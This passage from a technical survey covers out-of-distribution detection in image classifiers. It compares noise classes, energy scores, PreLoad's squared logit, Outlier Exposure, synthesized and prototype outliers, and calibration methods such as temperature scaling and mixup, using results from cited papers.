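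*Energy-based* detection scores an image by its energy, −log Σ e^(z_k), where the sum runs over the known classes. Fine-tuning lowers the energy of images from known classes and raises the energy of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy ranks images exactly as 1 − u does. A noise class is closely related to energy even without energy training, because its probability depends only on the gap between the extra logit and log Σ e^(z_k), which is the negative of the energy.

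To compare the methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them all on the same network with the same schedule. The outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR images. The table gives FPR@95. The averages cover seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including two kinds of noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 known: average | SVHN | CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-100 known: average | SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs |
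|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax confidence | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Uniform-output training | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| Noise class, 1 − u | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Noise class, highest known-class probability | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% |

Across five combinations of known classes and outliers, the three outlier-trained scores had an average FPR@95 between 19.3% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training (lower is better). With the noise class, accuracy was 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.6% on CIFAR-100, equal to or slightly above the ordinary network's.

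The near-OOD results are much less encouraging. The score 1 − u rejects house numbers best, but it accepts more photographs from the other CIFAR dataset than plain confidence does. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, every outlier-trained method in the table does worse on CIFAR-10 photographs than the ordinary network.

One likely reason is that the extra output learned to recognise the source of the pictures. Both CIFAR datasets come from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, while the outliers came from OpenImages. A photograph from the other CIFAR dataset looks like the known data, so the noise class gets little probability. Results on other images from the Tiny Images collection are consistent with this. With CIFAR-10 known, 1 − u let through 56.4% of them, more than the 53.4% for plain confidence. With CIFAR-100 known, the figures were 81.3% and 77.4%. Lee and Kang measured the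 same dataset-identity problem, which here arises in the training of the classifier itself.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safest score when the builder doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect. Their results support this for near OOD inputs, where that score beat 1 − u by 9 to 17 points. A builder who expects only far OOD inputs and has representative outliers may do better with 1 − u.

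Another design estimates the class of a picture separately from whether it belongs to any known class. The network has K ordinary class outputs and one further yes/no output, trained to tell known-class pictures from outliers. The two tasks share every layer except the output layer. The yes/no output can learn from unlabelled known-class pictures, which a noise class can't use directly. This design beat uniform-output training when only 10% of the known pictures had labels.

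Sharing the network seems to help the detector. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 was 19.6% for the shared version and 23.5% for a yes/no network trained on its own. The class outputs' FPR@95 also fell, from 53.0% to 29.3%, although their own loss never included an outlier. On CIFAR-100 it barely changed (67.6% and 67.2%), so this side effect isn't reliable.

### Where there are no training images

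The formula for u is useful only where the training data make p(x) or q(x) more than negligible. If both are zero, it gives 0/0. If both are tiny, it still gives a value, but training does almost nothing to make the network output that value. For example, with s at one half, densities of 10⁻³⁰ for the known classes and 10⁻²⁸ for the outliers give u = 0.99, but no training image ever falls near x, so the loss there is effectively zero whatever the network outputs. The output at x then depends on how the fitted logits happen to extend from regions with training data.

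Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the ideal score is defined only where the training data have positive density, so they prefer outlier data whose density is positive for every possible image. Uniform random noise meets this condition in theory, but a finite sample of it covers almost none of the possible images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so even if each could be only 0 or 1, there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible images.

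Uniform noise has another weakness as outlier data. Its density q is constant, so u depends only on p(x), and the ideal noise class ranks images just as an estimate of the known classes' density would. Such estimates do badly at detecting unfamiliar photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the equivalence with noise training, since a network can learn to tell natural pictures from static without learning much about what separates one kind of natural picture from another.

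Researchers have disagreed about whether uniform outputs or a noise class extends better beyond the outlier data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) favour the noise class, which they call a reject class. They rely on the theorem about confidence far from the training data, which shows that the logit with the steepest slope eventually becomes the largest in every unbounded region of a ReLU network's input space. A uniform-output model therefore stays unsure far from the data only if at least the leading logits have exactly equal slopes in every unbounded region, and nothing in training enforces that. A noise class only needs to have the steepest slope in each of these regions.

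One experiment used two-dimensional inputs to compare a uniform-output network with a network that had a reject class. The two known classes were round clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1, and any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. Both networks had two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. When the training outliers lay in a thin band around each cluster, the uniform-output network assigned high confidence to many points elsewhere in the square from −50 to 50 on each axis. The network with a reject class correctly rejected the test points.

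When the outliers covered the whole square, both networks worked and neither had a clear advantage. The dispute is therefore about outliers that cover only part of the space, as they usually do with images. Vernekar and colleagues found similar results with other layer sizes and input dimensions. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, the same failure was milder. However, the researchers tested only points inside the square, and they say they can't guarantee in theory that training will produce the solution they want.

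The theorem of Hein and colleagues shows why adding a noise class does not guarantee that a network will reject unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network with K + 1 linear outputs is still a ReLU network, so as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the confidence in one of the outputs approaches 1. That output may be the noise class or a known class. The "reject option" that Hein and colleagues dismissed is a rule that declines to answer when the classifier is unsure, not a trained extra class.

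A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose a ReLU network classifies a single number x, and the known classes have logits x and −x. The known inputs have |x| between 1 and 2, and the outliers have |x| between 3 and 8. If the noise class has the logit 2|x| − 2.5, the network rejects every input with |x| above 2.5. But ReLU units can also produce the logit 2|x| − 2.5 − 2·max(0, |x| − 9). This logit is the same up to |x| = 9 and then stays at 15.5, so the network assigns any input with |x| above 15.5 to a known class. Both logits give the same loss on every training example, so training could produce either one.

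Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested this in trained image classifiers in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They repeated each training run five times and multiplied uniform noise images by 10,000, which puts them far outside the range of valid pictures. On CIFAR-10, classifiers with an ordinary noise class had an average FPR@95 of 20 ± 20%, exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. For noise images moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction, the result was 40 ± 24.5%, which matches two failures in five. On SVHN, it was 80 ± 20% for both kinds of input, which matches four failures in five.

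The ordinary noise class often works far from the data, but this seems to depend on the random seed. Uniform-output training did much worse, failing on nearly all of the scaled noise images for four of the five datasets. These results support Vernekar and colleagues' preference for the noise class, but they don't guarantee that it will work far from the data.

### PreLoad: a logit that grows with the square

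Rashid and colleagues remove the dependence on luck by changing the extra logit. Their method, PreLoad, keeps the usual linear logits for the known classes and defines the noise class's logit as

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\,\phi_i(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_i > 0$$

where φ_i(x) is the i-th number in the embedding. In the code each weight is the exponential of a free parameter, which keeps it positive. A linear logit that rises in one direction of the embedding space falls in the opposite one. A sum of squares with positive weights rises in every direction, and it eventually outgrows any linear function.

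The paper proves two theorems about multiplying an input by a factor t that grows without limit. The first, which holds for any network, is that no known class's probability approaches 1. For a probability to approach 1, its logit would have to exceed the extra logit by an amount that grows without limit. A known logit can grow without limit only if the embedding does, and the extra logit then grows faster. If the known logits are bounded from above, they can exceed the extra logit by only a bounded amount, because the extra logit never drops below b_{K+1}.

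The first theorem is a weak guarantee, since a probability that levels off at 0.9999 satisfies it. Networks that normalise each embedding to a fixed scale, as transformers commonly do, have bounded logits, so they satisfy the theorem without PreLoad but can still be extremely confident.

The second theorem covers ReLU embeddings. For almost every input, multiplying it by a large enough factor t makes the noise class the most probable one. Beyond some value of t, the scaled input stays in a single linear region of the network, where the embedding grows linearly with t. The logits of the known classes then grow at most linearly, while the noise class's logit grows like t², so the noise class's probability approaches 1. The proof needs the embedding to keep growing as t increases, which a condition on the network's linear pieces ensures.

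Neither theorem specifies the required distance. For example, the embedding could be a single number x, with logits 2x and −2x for the known classes and an extra logit of 0.1x² − 3.

| x | Logits (class 1, class 2, extra) | Probability of class 1 | Probability of extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, −3 | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 2, −2, −2.9 | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 20, −20, 7 | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
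| 20 | 40, −40, 37 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 21.4 | 42.8, −42.8, 42.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 50, −50, 59.5 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The model picks the extra class only where 0.1x² − 3 exceeds 2x, which for positive x means x > 10 + √130, or about 21.4. If the known data lie between −3 and 3, an input of 10 is unfamiliar, yet the model assigns it to class 1 with probability close to 1. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the limit.

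Subtracting 0.1x² from all three logits explains the peak at x = 10, since subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change softmax. The extra logit becomes the constant −3, and the first becomes −0.1(x − 10)² + 10. The first class therefore has a prototype at 10, and the denominator contains a constant, as in the repaired distance softmax. PreLoad with equal weights is thus equivalent to a prototype head, and with unequal weights it measures distances on a different scale in each coordinate. But the linear weights determine where the implied prototypes are, and the known embeddings may be somewhere else. A prototype loss like that of Yang and colleagues would pull the embeddings and prototypes together, but PreLoad has none.

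The outlier data have to move the boundary closer. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.1, the extra class has the highest score beyond x = 3. Training on outliers at 5 or 10 would move the coefficient towards such a value, because assigning them to class 1 would give a large loss. PreLoad therefore needs suitable outliers, just as an ordinary noise class does.

Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 varied images as training outliers and ran each setting five times. The table gives their average FPR@95. The row for six ordinary test sets covers photographs, clothing pictures and valid noise images. One of the six is the near-OOD set, which also has its own row below.

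| Known classes and test images | Ordinary network | Uniform-output training | Ordinary noise class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: noise × 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10: noise moved 10,000 in a random direction | 99.7% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10: six ordinary test sets | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.8% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
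| CIFAR-100: noise × 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100: six ordinary test sets | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 photographs | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

PreLoad rejected every far-away input in every run on all five datasets, as did Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which scores embeddings by their density. On ordinary images, PreLoad and the plain noise class performed about equally, and when the known classes came from CIFAR-100, neither rejected CIFAR-10 photographs better than the ordinary network did. The squared logit fixes the failure on far-away inputs but helps little otherwise. Valid images can't be 10,000 times too bright, so the guarantee of rejecting far-away inputs matters more for data without fixed limits, such as some sensor readings.

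The extra class lowered accuracy in these experiments. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.3% for the ordinary network to 73.6% with a plain noise class and 71.9% with PreLoad. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.9% to 92.8% and 93.5%, respectively. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no such loss, so it may come from the training recipe or the outliers. Fine-tuning a finished classifier took less compute. Rashid and colleagues trained only the new logit for ten epochs, then the whole network for another ten. Accuracy stayed at 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, but the average FPR@95 on the ordinary test sets rose to 12.0% and 39.5%.

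With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, networks with a plain noise class accepted 26.5% of CIFAR-100 photographs here and 72.0% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment, although both experiments scored images by the noise class's probability. Ordinary networks accepted similar shares, 58.8% here and 60.4% there, so the difference came from the noise-class training. The training recipes differed in several ways, but the choice of outliers is the most obvious possible cause.

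## Choosing the examples that train the noise class

A noise class has to cover everything except the known classes, which is far too much to sample. A 28×28 image with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the format of MNIST digits, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A commenter in an online discussion of reliable agents raised the intuitive approach of collecting random noise, abstract shapes and other irrelevant inputs and labeling them all "garbage", but any such collection would cover almost none of the possible inputs.

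Drawing images uniformly from this space doesn't help, because nearly all of them look like static. A handwritten digit has several hundred almost black background pixels, and the chance that uniform noise gives 500 particular pixels a brightness below 10 is (10/256)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰⁴. Noise images also have nearly the same average brightness, about 127.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6. The noise class is therefore trained on only one narrow type of picture. Whoever trains the classifier has to pick a few kinds of outlier and rely on the network to generalise from them.

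### Noise and altered training images

Uniform or Gaussian noise takes almost no effort to use, because the training program can generate it for every batch and nobody has to check it for known classes. A network trained on it learns to reject similar noise but, as Bitterwolf and colleagues pointed out, learns little about telling one kind of photograph from another.

Altered training images resemble the known classes more closely. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used known-class images with added noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before. Altered images can also teach the classifier to reject noisy pictures of known classes, which is a problem if it should accept them.

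### Generated images near the class boundary

Outliers just outside the known classes might teach a tight boundary that also keeps out everything farther away. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), Kimin Lee and colleagues tried to produce them with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator G, which makes images, against a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Vernekar and colleagues write the joint objective, with θ for the classifier's weights, as

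$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\text{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

E_in is the average over training images, and E_G is the average over generated images. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The KL term measures how far the classifier's probabilities for generated images are from uniform. The classifier lowers this term by making those probabilities more uniform, and the generator lowers it by producing images for which they are already close to uniform. The last two terms are the usual GAN objective, which rewards the generator for realistic images. Together, the terms favour images that look fairly realistic but don't clearly belong to any class, and β controls how close these images lie to the known data.

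On a toy problem with two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary GAN filled the dense middle of the clusters, while the modified GAN produced points around their edges. On images, the joint training worked better than training on some sets of real outliers. However, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that even after much tuning, the generated samples didn't cover the whole boundary of the known data.

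Hendrycks and colleagues tested the GAN method with its public code. They used one network with default settings for all sets of test outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each set. The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real photographs. The figures are average AUROC.

| Known classes | Ordinary network | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real photographs |
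|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN added about two points and the photographs added about eight more. Hendrycks and colleagues left out larger images because the GAN could not generate them stably. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so this result is better evidence about 2018 GANs than about generated outliers in general. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated look-alikes as outliers, tested them on Tiny ImageNet, and concluded that generated look-alikes are useful for training.

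### Large collections of real images

Hendrycks and colleagues' Outlier Exposure fine-tunes a trained classifier for about ten epochs to give uniform probabilities on a large collection of real images, with a weight of 0.5 on the outlier loss. The same images can train a noise class instead, although Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than uniform outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the two approaches and found little difference on average.

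The outliers for CIFAR and SVHN classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the CIFAR pictures removed. For larger images, they came from ImageNet's roughly 22,000 categories, excluding the standard 1,000. With these outliers in training, the average AUROC over ten runs rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

Photographs can also teach a classifier to reject inputs that look nothing like photographs. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that the method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.6% for Gaussian noise, 98.4% for house numbers and 93.3% for CIFAR-100 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier on outlier photographs, and it became better at rejecting emojis.

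The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure, was 78.5% when the outliers came from 10 CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Adding more classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images photographs made almost no difference.

If outliers differ from the known data in some irrelevant way, the network can learn to detect that difference instead. In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results after preprocessing the outliers to look more like the known data. The Tiny Images outliers probably avoid this problem for CIFAR, which comes from the same collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their noise class on OpenImages photographs, and it seems to have learned to recognize their source. Using outliers close to the known data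 also has a drawback, since giving the hardest outliers more weight improved detection of difficult images but slightly weakened detection of noise.

Cleaning the outlier collection takes the most work. If the collection contains dogs, it trains a classifier with a dog class to reject dogs. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a fairly small collection, because the images overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

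### Outliers made in the embedding space

Two methods create outliers as embeddings instead of collecting images. *VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class, draws samples from it and keeps the least likely ones. Training then teaches the classifier to separate these samples from the embeddings of known classes. The method needs no data cleaning and also works for object detection. On that task, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it lowered FPR@95 by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method.

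The samples VOS generates stay close to the classes. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance, a typical sample lies about 22.6 from the centre, and the most distant of 10,000 samples lies only about 25 from it. VOS can therefore train a classifier to draw a boundary close to each class, but it provides no examples farther away. It also depends on how well the Gaussian fits each class.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), or NPOS, drops the Gaussian assumption. *OVOR* (2024), which reuses the method, sets out its steps:

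1. Compute the embeddings of the training images.
2. Pick the embeddings that lie farthest from their K-th nearest neighbour, which are probably at the edge of the data.
3. Add Gaussian noise to them to make candidates.
4. Keep the candidates farthest from their K-th nearest training embedding.

The noise can push a candidate back among the known embeddings. The classifier is then trained to reject a point that resembles known data, and *OVOR* notes that such points produce energy scores very far from the outlier threshold.

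Neither VOS nor NPOS helps consistently. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both on OpenOOD datasets in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the FPR@95 on house numbers was 2.5% for NPOS, 24.2% for softmax confidence and 59.2% for VOS. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the FPR@95 on MNIST images was 77.7% for NPOS, worse than the 63.5% for softmax confidence.

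### Outlier prototypes without outliers

Gong and colleagues' method, Prototypical Outlier Proxy (POP), combines a prototype head with a noise class and uses no outlier images. It fixes the prototypes of the known classes before training and places extra prototypes among them to represent unknown classes.

The prototypes' positions come from a tree of class names. The distance d between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, and the cosine of the angle between their prototypes is 1/(1 + d). In the CIFAR-10 tree, cat and horse meet at "animal", which has height 2, so their prototypes are 70.5° apart. Cat and truck meet at the top of the tree, which has height 3, so their prototypes are 75.5° apart. The outlier prototypes have d = 4, which puts them 78.5° from every known class and from one another. POP uses two outlier prototypes for CIFAR-10, 60 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for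 ImageNet-200.

The network scales each embedding to length 1. If θ_j is the angle between the embedding and prototype j, the loss for an image of class y is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\beta(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{\beta(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\beta\cos\theta_j}}$$

The sum covers the other known classes and all the outlier prototypes, and β is 10 for CIFAR-10. The penalty m is zero if the network classifies the image correctly, and otherwise equals one minus the similarity 1/(1 + d) between the true and predicted classes. For example, m is 0.67 if the network mistakes a cat for a horse and 0.75 if it mistakes a cat for a truck. POP scores a new image by multiplying its highest logit by the length of its embedding before scaling.

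No training image has an outlier prototype as its label, so these prototypes appear only in the denominator. Training pushes known images away from them but pulls no images towards them, so it doesn't ensure that unfamiliar images land near them. The push is also weak for a well-placed image. When an embedding lies exactly on its own prototype, that prototype adds e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to the denominator, while each outlier prototype adds e², or about 7.

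The table gives Gong and colleagues' average FPR@95 over five or six test sets.

| Known classes | Softmax confidence | VOS | NPOS | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 45.2% | 24.2% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.6% | 59.8% | 57.5% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 37.3% |

POP has the best average in each row, but much of its gain comes from the fixed class prototypes. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, these alone gave an FPR@95 of 27.5%. Adding the outlier prototypes lowered it to 23.9%, and adding the mistake penalty, which completes the method, lowered it to 21.3%. The complete method scored 16.5% in the main results, and the difference between its two scores is larger than the 3.6-point reduction from the outlier prototypes.

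The method is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-100, FPR@95 was 47.8% with β = 5 and rose to 53.1% with β = 10 and 57.5% with β = 20, which is no better than softmax confidence. With random prototypes that ignored the class tree, it was 63.1%. The method again did poorly on near OOD inputs. The CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 66.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 59.1% for softmax confidence.

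POP's clearest advantage is speed. In tests by Gong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, training took 9.0 seconds with POP, 21.6 with VOS and 65.0 with NPOS, presumably for one pass over the training images. Scoring a test set took 5.5 seconds with POP and 107 with NPOS, which compares each new image with the stored training embeddings.

### Outlier training with hundreds of classes

Images that contain none of the known classes become harder to find as the number of known classes grows. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on either 500 ImageNet classes or 217 scene classes from Places. They used photographs from the other collection as background, excluding overlapping classes. Their method trains the network to give background images uniform probabilities and embeddings near zero, without adding an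 extra output. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, averaged over five runs.

| Unfamiliar images | ImageNet known, ordinary training | ImageNet known, with background | Places known, ordinary training | Places known, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.6% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 99.2% |
| The other collection | 82.3% | 91.0% | 60.4% | 86.0% |
| Unseen classes, same collection | 78.5% | 79.5% | 58.9% | 60.0% |

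The large gains on the other collection are probably inflated, since the background images also came from that collection. Detection of unseen classes from the same collection as the known classes improved by only about one point. Roady and colleagues conclude that a background class can help if a suitable one exists, but that finding one for a large image dataset is impractical.

Newer results are more encouraging, but only for elaborate methods. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-1K classifier for four epochs with outliers from the much larger ImageNet-21K. Plain Outlier Exposure had an average FPR@95 of 61.9%, compared with 75.2% for softmax confidence and 49.5% for Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers.

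The paper's own method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in the embedding space, one that reconstructs known embeddings well and one that reconstructs outliers well. The score is the difference between the two reconstruction errors. RecOE reached 36.3%. It was slightly worse than Mahalanobis++ on far OOD (31.5% against 27.9%) but much better on near OOD (41.2% against 71.2%).

This gain is uncertain for two reasons. The classifier behind the Mahalanobis++ figures had an accuracy of 68.7%, while the fine-tuned RecOE network had 75.7%, so part of the difference may come from a better classifier. The training and test data may also overlap, because the categories in the SSB-hard test set come from ImageNet-21K. Anyone who trains on that collection has to remove those categories from the training data or use a different test set.

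Training is also slow, at 4,351 seconds per epoch, or nearly five hours for four epochs. Learning only the two sets of directions on a frozen network took 449 seconds per epoch and gave an FPR@95 of 46.8%, close to that of Mahalanobis++.

### Transfer to unseen kinds of outlier

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows in a small experiment how a noise class can fail to generalise. The researchers trained a network on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the noise class.

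*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found a similar limit for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the method raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence on six other datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. But with the Tiny ImageNet classes split into known and unseen ones, it lowered the AUROC on the unseen classes from 79.8% to 78.7%. *BootOOD* (2025) suggests that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect near-OOD inputs, and instead builds pseudo-outliers from the embeddings of the known classes.

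Transfer to new kinds of outliers can work very well when the known classes are narrow. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Shah trained its noise class on 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of varied photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The network's AUROC was at least 99.9% on cars, textures and flowers, which it had not seen in training. Training a network to give uniform outputs on the same outliers produced AUROCs between 82.6% and 93.3%.

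Shah treats the noise class as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but the uniform-output network also trained on the same outliers. However, the noise-class network started from general ImageNet weights, while the uniform-output network started from the finished leaf classifier. The test was also easy in one respect, because its cars, textures and flowers, like the training outliers, differ from close-ups of apple leaves. No test set consisted of leaves from other crops or leaves with unknown diseases.

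Outlier training can also harm the classifier. When Shah set the learning rate and the outlier weight too high, the uniform-output network gave uncertain predictions for the leaves too. Training it from scratch on about 10,000 images was unstable, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training from scratch could beat fine-tuning on larger datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered versions of known-class images by more than 10% and did not improve detection of MNIST digits.

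The right outliers therefore depend on the inputs that the classifier will meet.

| Unfamiliar inputs expected | Outlier data to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Static, blank frames, sensor faults | Noise and plain images generated during training, mixed with photographs | Noise alone teaches little about photographs |
| Unrelated photographs, with few or narrow known classes | A varied collection of real photographs, cleaned of known classes | The network may learn the source of the pictures |
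| Unrelated photographs, with hundreds of known classes | None at first: score distances to class means, and add a large collection only if it does better | Known or test classes hidden in the collection |
| Look-alikes of known classes | Real photographs of many of the expected look-alikes | Little transfer to look-alikes of other classes |
| Unknown, with no outlier images available | Fixed class prototypes with outlier prototypes | Sensitive to settings and weak on look-alikes |
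| Blurred or noisy pictures of known classes that the classifier should accept | None of these pictures: train on them with their true labels | Outlier training may still lower accuracy on them |

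## Checking whether overconfidence has fallen

When a paper reports that a training method reduces overconfidence, the evidence may answer any of three questions:

1. Does confidence match accuracy on in-distribution inputs? The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this.
2. Is confidence on OOD inputs close to chance? The mean confidence on OOD inputs measures this.
3. Can a score separate in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs? AUROC and FPR@95 measure this.

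Suppose a ten-class classifier has 80% accuracy and 90% average confidence on test pictures of its known classes, and 85% average confidence on photographs of unknown classes. Adding a noise class lowers average confidence on the unknown photographs to 15%, close to the chance level of 10%, but leaves accuracy and confidence on the known classes unchanged. The noise class has reduced overconfidence on the unknown photographs, but the classifier is still wrong on known-class pictures twice as often as its confidence implies.

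This is expected, because a good noise class gets almost no probability on a picture that clearly resembles the known data. The next table compares this classifier with two others, which are also invented.

| Classifier | Accuracy on known classes | Confidence on known classes | Confidence on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| With a noise class | 80% | 90% | 15% |
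| With logits divided by 1.23 | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| With low confidence on everything | 80% | 15% | 12% |

Dividing the logits closes the gap between confidence and accuracy on known classes but leaves confidence on unknown ones far above chance. The figures assume that the nine other logits are equal for each picture. The last classifier has low confidence on unknown photographs, but it is underconfident by 65 points on known ones, and its confidence would probably separate known from unknown photographs poorly.

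A single calibration figure for a mixed test set can hide these differences. If half the test pictures are unknown photographs and every answer on them counts as wrong, the ordinary classifier has 40% accuracy and 87.5% average confidence, a gap of 47.5 points. The noise class lowers average confidence to 52.5%, which reduces the gap to 12.5 points. Calibration seems much better, but the gap on known classes is still 10 points.

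A noise class can also improve the ECE by accident. If it takes 10% of the probability on every known-class picture, 90% confidence becomes 81%, which nearly closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. But the probability it takes depends on the share of outliers in training, so a different share could bring the gap back. The builder should compute the ECE from the confidence scores that users will see, on the known-class pictures that the system accepts.

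### Temperature scaling and mixup

Dividing the logits by a constant T is called *temperature scaling*. The builder trains the network as usual, then picks the T that minimises the average −log p_y on held-out pictures of known classes. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The procedure uses no OOD inputs.

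*Mixup* changes the training data instead. It blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, a cat blended with a truck gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". The program draws a new λ between 0 and 1 for each blend, and a setting α controls how often the blends are close to even.

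Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, compared the two methods on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar inputs were ImageNet photographs of other classes and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training pictures. The table gives the AUROC of confidence. Dropout, in the last row, averages ten predictions made with random units switched off.

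| Method | ImageNet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Dropout | 78.9% | 70.6% |

Temperature scaling gave lower confidence than mixup on the ImageNet photographs, but noticeably higher confidence on noise. Its AUROC was close to chance on both. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to lower confidence on both known and unfamiliar inputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC changes only when the order of the scores changes.

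Temperature scaling can change the order of pictures by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose a known picture has a logit of 4 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and an unfamiliar picture has logits of 4 and 2.5 for two classes and −8 for the other eight. Softmax gives the known picture 86% confidence and the unfamiliar one 82%. With T = 2, the figures are 45% and 67%, so the unfamiliar picture scores higher.

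Even so, a fall of more than 24 points on photographs is surprisingly large and may reflect something particular to this experiment. Temperature scaling doesn't always harm detection. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) notes that the best detector in Roady and colleagues' ImageNet tests was ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input. Good calibration on known classes does not guarantee good detection. The evidence for Mixup's advantage on noise comes from one network and one known dataset.

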